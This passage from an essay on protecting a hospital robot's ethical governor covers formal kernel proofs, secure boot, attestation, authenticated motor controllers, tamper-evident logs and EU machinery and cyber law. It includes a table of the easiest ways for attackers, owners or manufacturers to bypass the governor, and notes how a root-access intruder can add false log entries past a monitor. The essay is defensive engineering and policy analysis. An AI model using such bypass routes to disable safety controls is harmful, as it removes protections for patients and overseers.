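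DARPA goes too far, however, when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. seL4's developers acknowledge that the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter was informal. The hackers could also still send false camera data to the mission manager. Only ordinary checks, which nobody had proved sufficient, protected against this input falsification. The exercise also did not allow the hackers to replace the mission computer.

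The developers add that their method works less well when security depends on large trusted programs. The method would suit a collision monitor but not Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's ethical substrate, which includes a theorem prover and a model of the outside world.

DARPA lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks among the other vehicles that have since used the method. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes Collins Aerospace's work on a mission computer that handles several levels of classified data on small unmanned aircraft. An unrestricted version for development combines seL4 with several virtual machines and flight software based on ArduPilot, a popular free autopilot.

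### From the power switch to the motors

seL4 protects the governor once seL4 is running. To make sure that it does run, and that nobody drives the motors some other way, the robot needs protection in the hardware.

*Secure boot* controls which programs run at startup. When the robot switches on, its processor first runs a short program that the chip maker has built permanently into the chip. The chip also holds a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. The built-in program checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the kernel and the governor in the same way. If a thief tries to start the robot from another disk, startup stops at the first program without a valid signature.

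The code that performs these checks can have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported one in December in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that verifies firmware. A mistake in the update process could have let the chip run unverified firmware.

*Rollback protection* keeps old software from being reinstalled. Last year's version of the governor may have a known flaw, but the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid, so a thief could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. The chip therefore keeps a counter c that can only increase. It accepts software with version number v only if v ≥ c, and once a new version has proved reliable, the chip raises c to v. This also stops a hospital that finds the new version's rules too weak from returning to an earlier one. If DJI's drones worked this way, a police force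 that wanted the old no-fly blocks back could not reinstall the software that contained them.

*Remote attestation* lets a computer elsewhere find out what the robot has started. During start-up, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one, and a security chip combines it with the previous result:

m(new) = H(m(old) ‖ H(next program))

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two items. Changing any program in the chain changes the final value of m. The hospital's server sends the robot a random number, and the security chip signs m together with that number, so that an old recorded answer won't pass. If m is wrong, the server can withhold the staff list and send no delivery jobs. Attestation doesn't stop the robot from moving, though, and it shows only which programs the robot started, so it may miss an attack on a program that is already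 running.

A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer where programs can run and store keys beyond the reach of the operating system. Intel, AMD and ARM build versions into their processors. Abela and colleagues point out that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on all three, because the protected programs share circuits with everything else on the processor. A separate security chip is slower but doesn't share those circuits. Neither helps much if the operating system can send commands to the motors without passing them through the protected governor.

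*Authenticated motor controllers* prevent that. The governor and the motor controller share a secret key k. For each approved command, the governor sends the command, a message number n and a tag:

tag = MAC(k, n ‖ command)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation that nobody can reproduce without the key. The controller repeats the calculation and turns the wheels only if the tags match and n is higher than in the last message. The check on n prevents anyone from replaying a recorded command. If no valid command arrives for half a second, the controller stops the motors. Without the key, someone who plugs a laptop into the motor cable can't move the robot.

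A classic CAN bus message carries at most eight bytes of data, so a designer might shorten the tag to four bytes, which allows about 4.3 billion possible values. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 25 days to try half of them, and a correct guess would forge only one command. The controller could also lock itself after a few bad tags, but then anyone who could reach the cable could immobilise the robot.

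### A log that an intruder can't rewrite

The log that Abela and colleagues designed to reveal alterations is part of RV-TEE, a larger design that adds monitors to a trusted execution environment. The keys stay inside a hardware security module, which can be as simple as a USB stick. A monitor outside the module tracks which functions the robot's programs call and what data cross the boundary, and could raise an alarm if, for example, a secret key was about to leave.

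They kept the monitor outside the protected hardware because that hardware has little memory and computing power, and because every program added to it might contain a flaw. But this leaves the monitor exposed to intruders with root access, since their container protects it only from intruders without it. They rely on the log to deal with intruders who have root access.

The security module starts with a long string of random bytes, and investigators keep a copy elsewhere. For each new entry, the module takes the next unused piece of the string, C, and calculates

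tag = HMAC(C, file name ‖ position in file ‖ length ‖ position in string ‖ entry)

HMAC is a common type of message authentication code. The module then overwrites C with fresh random data, so the original piece no longer exists anywhere on the robot.

Suppose the log records at 14:00 that badge 118 opened drawer 3, and at 14:05 the technician who owns that badge gains root access and changes the badge number in the entry to 117. The altered entry needs a new tag, which the technician can't calculate without the destroyed piece. Deleting the entry doesn't work either, because the positions of the remaining entries would be inconsistent. But from 14:05 the technician can add false entries and have the module tag them as genuine.

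The random string also runs out. At 32 bytes per entry and ten entries a second, the robot would use about 28 megabytes of it a day. Abela and colleagues mention a later version of the method that needs less memory. They had connected a monitoring tool called Larva to ROSMonitoring on a ROS-based system, but were still building the rest.

Such a log would give the Bristol group's ethical black box protection against editing, which its draft standard lacks. seL4 could also improve on the container, because a monitor in its own seL4 compartment would keep running after an intruder gained root access to the robot's Linux system.

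### The locks on nuclear weapons

Even with all these protections, a robot's motors would still work without its governor. Coupling is meant to make the motors depend on the governor. The most elaborate example is the *permissive action link*, the lock that prevents unauthorised use of an American nuclear weapon.

The United States began developing these locks around 1960, largely because it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries. Inspectors had found an aircraft on an allied runway with working nuclear bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control over it was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle.

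The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Designers soon recognised that someone could wire around a lock attached to a weapon's circuits, so they buried later locks inside the weapon and wrapped them in a protective skin. Breaking the skin, or entering too many wrong codes, disables the weapon, which must go back to the factory for reassembly. Getting past the lock therefore takes about as much work as rebuilding the weapon.

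The details are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well this works. Published accounts from the 1980s claimed that even experts with the drawings and a national laboratory's resources would fail without the code. In 1976, an American admiral had told Congress only that the locks made an unauthorised detonation less likely.

The people in charge of the weapons were a weak point. Military commanders resisted the locks for years, and in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had none. At missile silos inside the United States, the unlock code was reportedly 00000000. If so, the lock's own custodians had configured it to give no protection.

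A robot maker could copy the principle by putting the governor, the motor controllers and the drawer controls in one sealed unit. Sensors in the casing would erase the keys if anyone opened it, and without the keys the unit could not decrypt the software that runs the motors. Ashby's ethics modules needed a link of this kind. But a false alarm would also disable the robot. If a knock from a lift door erased the keys, the 100-kilogram robot would be stuck in the hospital corridor until the manufacturer replaced the unit.

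Coupling also has an economic limit. Let B be the cost of bypassing the lock, R the cost of getting a similar machine without one, and V the value of that machine to the attacker. Tampering or replacement is worthwhile if

min(B, R) < V

Once B exceeds R, strengthening the lock further achieves nothing, because the attacker will buy or build a replacement. R is enormous for a nuclear weapon but much lower for a delivery robot, which is mostly motors, wheels, batteries and a cabinet that anyone can buy.

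### Removing the governor from the hospital robot

Each row of the table adds one of these protections to the hospital robot and keeps the ones above it. Each cell gives the easiest remaining way to run the motors without the governor.

| Protection added | Planning software or remote attacker | Owner or thief | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the governor is a ROS program on Linux | Stop the governor, or publish speeds on the wheels' topic | Delete the governor, or start the computer from another disk | Send an update |
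| seL4, with the governor in its own compartment | Exploit a mistake in the governor's code | Install ordinary Linux in place of seL4 | Send an update |
| Secure boot and rollback protection | No change | Exploit a flaw in the boot code, or plug another computer into the motor cable | Sign and send an update |
| A second signature, from the hospital, on any change to the governor | No change | No change | Persuade the hospital to sign, or hide a trap door in the original software |
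| Authenticated motor controllers | No change | Extract the key, or replace the motor controllers | No change |
| A sealed unit that erases its keys when opened | No change | Replace all the control boards and write software for them | No change |

seL4 does nearly all the work against the planning software and remote attackers. The hardware protections are mainly for people who can open the cabinet, although secure boot also keeps a remote attacker from installing altered software that survives a restart. A remote attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key gains the manufacturer's options.

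The owner and the thief face the same obstacles inside the machine, but attestation can add one outside it for the owner. The table omits attestation because it can't stop the motors. If a hospital's own technicians fitted new motor controllers, a server that required a valid report would give the robot no jobs. That would matter to the hospital but not to a thief, who has no use for the hospital's jobs. The technicians might control the server as well, unless the manufacturer or the pharmacy's supplier ran it.

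The time and money these steps take depend on the robot, so the following figures are rough guesses. Deleting a program takes a technician a few minutes, and replacing seL4 with Linux takes a few days, mostly spent on drivers. If the motors are a standard type, a capable hobbyist could fit new controllers in a weekend for a few hundred dollars. Replacing every board, which amounts to building a new robot on the old chassis, might take a small team several weeks.

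No protection inside the robot can prevent this last step, because none of the protected parts are still in use. Someone could do the same to the stolen military robot in the 2015 proposal, at greater expense. The table is irrelevant to many thieves, though, because a person who wants only the morphine can force the drawer open with a crowbar.

### What a proof leaves open

seL4 protects a governor with bad rules just as well as one with good rules. Suppose a typing error lets the hospital robot open its drawers for any four-digit PIN. An intruder can't alter the rule, but neither can the pharmacist who discovers the error on a Saturday night, because the correction needs two signatures. Every protection in the table makes repairs slower as well as sabotage harder.

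Engineers could prove the governor correct too, but they would first have to define "correct". In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification matches what people want. In one of their examples, an AI system translated a piece of algebra into a formal statement. The algebra assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached a wrong answer, but the AI specified that x must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a statement with an impossible assumption is always provable.

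The robot's speed rule could fail without any such trick. Engineers might prove that the governor halves the speed whenever the scanner reports at least four points in the slowdown zone. But if the scanner sits 40 centimetres above the floor, it will miss a crawling baby, and the robot will drive towards the baby at full speed even though the proof is valid.

#### Proofs written by AI

In 2015 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord worried that very few people were trained to verify an ethical substrate. AI has largely removed that obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

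Claude converted the libraries' existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that an independent checker, Rocq, verified the proofs. They cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment.

These limits would rule out a whole kernel, which must handle interrupts from many devices, but they suit a simple governor quite well because it can run as one loop that reads a command, checks it and passes it on. Freedom from memory errors is also what a governor on seL4 needs to withstand malformed messages from the planner.

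Long proofs also take far less human effort than they used to. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude proved a recent theorem in financial mathematics in Isabelle, the system used for seL4's proofs. Claude wrote the complete proof, more than 100,000 lines, in three weeks. Traytel, who knew little about the subject, repeatedly encouraged it to keep going and occasionally suggested looking at an archive of existing proofs. The result is about half the length of seL4's proof, which took 20 person-years. The comparison is loose because proving a theorem about investment is different from verifying a kernel, and a proof's length does not necessarily reflect its difficulty.

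No one has to trust the AI's reasoning, either. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that invented proof steps do little harm in this field, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

Now that proofs take less work, larger programs can count as "small enough to verify", so Anderson's third requirement is a weaker objection to elaborate governors. But someone must still specify how a program should behave before it can be verified, a point Metz makes in *Cyber Defence* about the companies that hope to verify the world's software.

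In Anthropic's bug tests, which Help Net Security also reported, researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs and asked it to find them by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. It found eight when it had to work out what rules the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rules. The rules for the hospital robot would have to define who counts as an authorised person.

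## What the law requires, and the owner's right to modify

Vanderelst and Winfield wanted legislation because they doubted that engineers could keep a robot's ethics intact. The main European law on the subject, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to protect a machine's safety software against tampering and to build in a record of changes to it. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Many owners, repairers and programmers object to such locks, and some licences and laws reflect some of their objections.

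### What the Machinery Regulation demands

The regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts that are sold or first used in the EU, so it would normally cover the hospital delivery robot. It excludes weapons and machines designed for military or police purposes. Arkin's armed robots and the stolen NATO robot in the 2015 proposal therefore fall outside it, although disabling a governor would do the most harm on such machines.

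Its section on "protection against corruption", which here means damage to software or data by accident or on purpose, contains four main duties:

- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to the machine's safety and protect them "adequately".
- Connecting another device, by cable or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- Anyone checking the machine must be able to find out easily, at any time, which safety software is installed.
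- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, legitimate or not.

Another section requires a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software. The log must stay enabled for five years after each upload. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Operators must not be able to change settings in ways that could create a hazard, and the Machinery Regulation counts people who maintain and repair a machine as operators. The manufacturer should therefore make it impossible for a hospital technician to set the collision monitor's slowdown ratio to 1.

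Protective devices must also fail closed and must not be easy to bypass. But technicians sometimes need to move a machine with a protective device off, for instance to free a robot wedged against a wall. The law allows a special mode for this, in which all other modes are disabled, the machine moves only while somebody holds down a control, and the risk is reduced, for example by low speed. With this mode, a hospital has less reason to leave the monitor off all day.

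These duties combine tamper resistance with tamper evidence, but the word "adequately" has no fixed meaning. The text also does not require a copy of the log to be kept away from the machine, even though a technician who replaces the robot's computer removes the log with it.

The duties fall on manufacturers, with lesser ones for importers and distributors, and the national penalties apply to those businesses. A hospital that tampers with its own robot breaches this particular law only if the tampering makes it a manufacturer, which can happen.

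#### Physical safety and ethical rules

The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". The hospital robot's speed rule fits this easily, since a heavy cabinet can knock a patient over. The medicine rule is about who is entitled to a drug. A lawyer could stretch the definition to include the drawer lock, because stolen morphine can damage somebody's health, but the detailed requirements deal with dangers such as crushing, electric shock, heat, noise and fumes. A robot that moved at a safe speed could probably meet those requirements even if it sold drugs to people who weren't entitled to them.

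How engineers divide the governor into programs therefore affects how much of it this law requires the manufacturer to protect. If one program enforces both rules, the whole program is critical to safety and the manufacturer must protect all of it. If each rule has its own program, which makes verification easier, the manufacturer must protect only the one that limits speed.

#### What changed in 2026

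Industry associations asked the European Commission to delay the corruption and logging requirements until 11 December 2027. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), they complained that the technical standards would not appear until late 2026 and that nobody had explained what the authorities expected of the log. They put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the basic control design that several models may share. About 90 per cent of the itemised cost was for six full-time employees over two years.

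The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the confederation argued that companies that had not prepared since the rules were announced would not do so given more time.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the starting date, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. But under the amendment, the detailed requirements of the EU's AI Act no longer apply directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that until then no equivalent AI-specific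 rules will govern these systems.

For ethical governors, the wording of the new requirements matters more than the gap. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the amendment requires the Commission to add only "health and safety requirements" that reflect the act. It is unclear whether these will cover rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and ISO 10218

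The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act starts to apply, manufacturers will have to protect a product's commands, programs and configuration against any change "not authorised by the user". This requirement applies whatever the software is for, so it protects the medicine rule as much as the speed rule.

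However, the user of a hospital robot is the hospital, so the act protects the robot for the hospital against thieves and remote attackers but does not stop the hospital from authorising a dangerous change. The act also lets users opt out of the activity log it requires, while the Machinery Regulation has no opt-out for the log it requires. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws by letting the hospital turn off general monitoring but not the record of changes to safety software.

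The act does not apply to medical devices or to products made only for defence, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. A cart that carries medicine is probably not a medical device, but a robot that administers it might be. One duty is already in force: since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting it, even in products sold before that date.

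ISO 10218 is the international standard for factory robots. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. Manufacturers and the companies that install robots must assess such threats and prevent unauthorised access that could cause harm. Standards are not legally binding by themselves, but buyers write them into contracts, and EU law presumes that a machine is compliant if it follows a standard the EU has officially listed. ISO 10218 excludes service robots that operate among the public, so the hospital robot would need a different standard. Like the Remote ID rule for drones, these laws and standards mostly let the manufacturer choose the technique.

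### The case against locks

An owner may need to modify a robot to make it safer. The hospital robot's scanner, for example, sits 40 centimetres above the floor and misses a crawling baby. The hospital's technicians could fit a second scanner near the ground in an afternoon. But if the governor accepts only configurations signed by the manufacturer, it will not use the new scanner until the manufacturer signs a configuration that includes it. Until then, the signing requirement keeps the robot more dangerous than it would be with both scanners working.

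Locks can also protect a manufacturer's market. In December 2023 the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector reported that some trains made by Newag had failed to start after independent workshops serviced them. The group found code that disabled a train if it had spent several days at coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. Newag denied responsibility and sued the hackers. Whoever wrote it, the code was an effective example of coupling, though its check was unrelated to safety.

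Outsiders also need to study machines. Independent researchers found the flaws in Aethon's hospital robots, DJI's drones and Unitree's humanoids. In July 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency advised against letting car owners break the locks on their cars' software, partly because owners might make changes that increased emissions. Hundreds of thousands of pickup owners did make such changes. But two months after giving that advice, the agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its own diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and the locks had made that software harder to inspect.

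The argument that people need to study a governor supports publishing its code more than it supports letting owners modify it. A manufacturer could publish the code in full and still use digital signatures to stop the robot from running altered copies, because signing code does not hide it. Researchers could then find a bad rule, but the owner could not correct it.

The most serious objection to tamper resistance is that it lets whoever controls the robot's software enforce whatever ethical rules they choose. People broadly agree about braking distances, but they disagree about many ethical rules. A manufacturer might, by choice or on a government's orders, program its robots to refuse to handle a medicine that is legal where the hospital is but banned in the manufacturer's own country. Stronger tamper resistance would make it harder for the hospital to override that rule.

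These arguments are strongest when the owner bears the risk of a change. A patient who shares a corridor with a robot never agreed to let its owner make it faster, and the evidence from trucks and diesel pickups shows that many owners put their own convenience first. But a locked rule that is wrong can also harm that patient. The case for a lock therefore depends on how confident people can be in the rule it protects, and that confidence is much easier to justify for a speed limit than for a general theory of right and wrong.

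### A licence, a copyright law and a router rule

In 2007, the Free Software Foundation published version 3 of its GNU General Public License (GPL), which bans some locks that stop owners from running modified software. The ban was a response to TiVo, a video recorder whose maker released the source code of the Linux system inside but designed the recorder to reject modified versions. Under version 3, a company that sells a consumer product containing the licensed software must give buyers whatever they need to install and run a modified version, including any keys.

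The ban covers only goods for personal, family or household use, so a robot built for hospitals is normally exempt. It also does not apply if nobody, not even the company, can install a changed version, for instance because the software is in read-only memory. The company need not support a modified device, and a network may block the device if the modification seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

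The read-only exception would permit the "immutable hardware level" that Bringsjord and his co-authors want, even in a household robot. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could then correct a mistake. A licence binds only companies that use software released under it. Linux and the seL4 kernel use version 2 of the GPL, which has no such explicit rule about keys, and most of ROS 2 uses a licence that permits locks.

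Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an owner in the United States can break the law merely by bypassing a digital lock on software in their own machine. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. Those issued in October 2024 let owners of cars, tractors and other land vehicles bypass locks for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. For consumer products and medical devices, the exemptions cover diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Repair means restoring the device to its original specifications, so it would not include removing a governor.

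Officials also added commercial food-preparation equipment, such as restaurant ice-cream machines, but rejected a wider request for commercial and industrial equipment. A hospital delivery robot does not clearly belong to any of these groups. The exemptions are narrower than the GPL's ban because they remove a legal penalty without requiring anyone to hand over a key. Selling tools for breaking the locks generally remains illegal.

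The third dispute shows how a narrow safety rule can lead manufacturers to lock a whole device. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted Wi-Fi routers to stay within their permitted frequencies and power, partly because some wireless equipment had interfered with weather radar at airports. In guidance issued in 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers how they prevented owners from installing other firmware, and named DD-WRT, a popular free program, as an example. The cheapest way to comply was to lock the entire router. Users protested that free firmware often fixed security flaws that manufacturers had ignored.

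In November 2015 the FCC rewrote the guidance to explain that it wanted to restrict the radio, not ban open-source firmware. TP-Link, a large manufacturer, began locking its routers against other firmware anyway. In August 2016 it paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case and agreed to look for a secure way to allow other firmware. The violation had come from TP-Link's own software, which let users exceed American power limits by changing the country setting, so locking out other firmware would not have prevented it.

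### Possible compromises

The router dispute suggests locking only the safety part. On the hospital robot, the speed monitor and the key to the motor controllers could sit in a locked compartment, and the hospital could still replace the planner, the maps and the screens. The technicians' low scanner could work with this design if the monitor allowed extra sensors to tighten its limit but never loosen it.

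This compromise suits a small governor but becomes less useful as the governor's task grows. The ethical substrate in the 2015 proposal is broad enough to catch the drug-selling robot, but that breadth would also give whoever held its keys control over the whole machine. They could veto anything the owner installed, including a competitor's navigation program.

A second possibility is to *allow changes but record them*. Many Android phones do roughly this. The owner may unlock the phone and install another operating system, but the phone then displays a warning each time it starts. If anyone could see that a robot had been altered, nurses would at least know to be careful around it. The log required by the Machinery Regulation is less public. Its only purpose is to let manufacturers demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and the regulation gives an injured patient no right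 to see it.

Regulators could also *license the people who make changes*. European car makers must give independent garages access to security-related repair information, such as the data for programming keys, once the garage and its staff pass an accreditation check. Under a similar scheme for robots, a hospital's own technicians could qualify to make changes without depending on the manufacturer's goodwill. Like Virginia's penalties for tampering with a speed limiter, a licence works by giving people something to lose. Licensing adds fees and delay, though, and a licensed technician can still be dishonest.

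#### Making the modifier the manufacturer

The Machinery Regulation relies on a fourth approach, in which anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. The modifier must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the machine complies. In outline, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market is substantial if

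U ∧ (N ∨ I) ∧ (G ∨ S)

where U means that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, N that it creates a new hazard, and I that it increases an existing risk. G means that the machine now needs extra guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, and S that it needs extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The definition works well if the hospital bolts an arm onto its delivery robot. The arm creates a new hazard that requires a change to the safety system, so the hospital becomes the manufacturer of the altered robot.

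The definition fits sabotage less well. If a technician deletes the collision monitor, the risk clearly increases, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old protection, so the hospital's lawyer could argue that the robot needs no *extra* device. If the technician instead weakens the monitor through a setting that the manufacturer supplied, the lawyer could also argue that the manufacturer foresaw the change. Courts may well reject both arguments, but the wording does not rule them out.

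An update from the manufacturer falls outside the definition because the manufacturer planned it. The manufacturer must still take corrective action if it has reason to believe a machine it sold does not comply. That duty might restrain a robot maker that wanted to replace a speed limit with a warning, as DJI did with its no-fly zones.

Private owners who alter their own machines for their own use are exempt from a manufacturer's duties, even if the change is substantial. The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient, since it normally treats outsiders who modify a product as manufacturers only if they then supply it to others. Under that act, a hospital could reprogram all its own robots without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

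### Who should hold the update keys

Under any of these compromises, someone has to sign changes to the locked part. DJI's update and the truck owners' passwords showed that neither the manufacturer nor the hospital should hold the only key. Requiring both to sign solves that problem, but then a dispute or bankruptcy can block an urgent repair.

A better arrangement is to give keys to three parties and accept any two signatures. The third might be one of the independent bodies that already assess whether machines comply with EU law. Suppose that over a robot's life each key has a probability p of being stolen, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that thieves obtain at least two of the three is

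3p² − 2p³

The same formula gives the chance that at least two keys become unavailable, if p is the chance of losing each one. With p at 5 per cent in both cases, an invented figure, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Signatures needed | Thieves can approve a change | Nobody can approve a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 5% | 5% |
| Manufacturer and hospital | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of manufacturer, hospital and independent body | 0.7% | 0.7% |

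In practice, the risks to the three keys are not independent, because one flaw in the signing software could expose them all. The third keyholder, the independent body, may not be neutral, since manufacturers usually pay the bodies that assess their machines. Even so, the arrangement is useful because it lets the hospital and the independent body repair the robot after the manufacturer has gone.

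Manufacturers sometimes close while owners still depend on them. Embodied, an American company, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down, and its Moxie companion robots for children (unrelated to the hospital robot Moxi) relied on its servers. Luckily for the owners, the company still had staff to issue an update before it closed, which let owners connect the robots to replacement software running on their own computers.

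European law offers only limited help here. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for as long as the product is expected to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A company that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The act's preamble says manufacturers should "consider" releasing the source code when support ends.

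Source code is not enough if the robot has secure boot, because the robot will not run the hospital's corrected governor without a valid signature. The hospital also needs the signing key, or a final update that makes the robot accept a new one. The purchase contract could require the manufacturer to deposit the key with a third party, who would release it if the company closed. Without such a clause, a liquidator might sell the key with the company's other assets, and the buyer could then rewrite the rules of every robot still in service.
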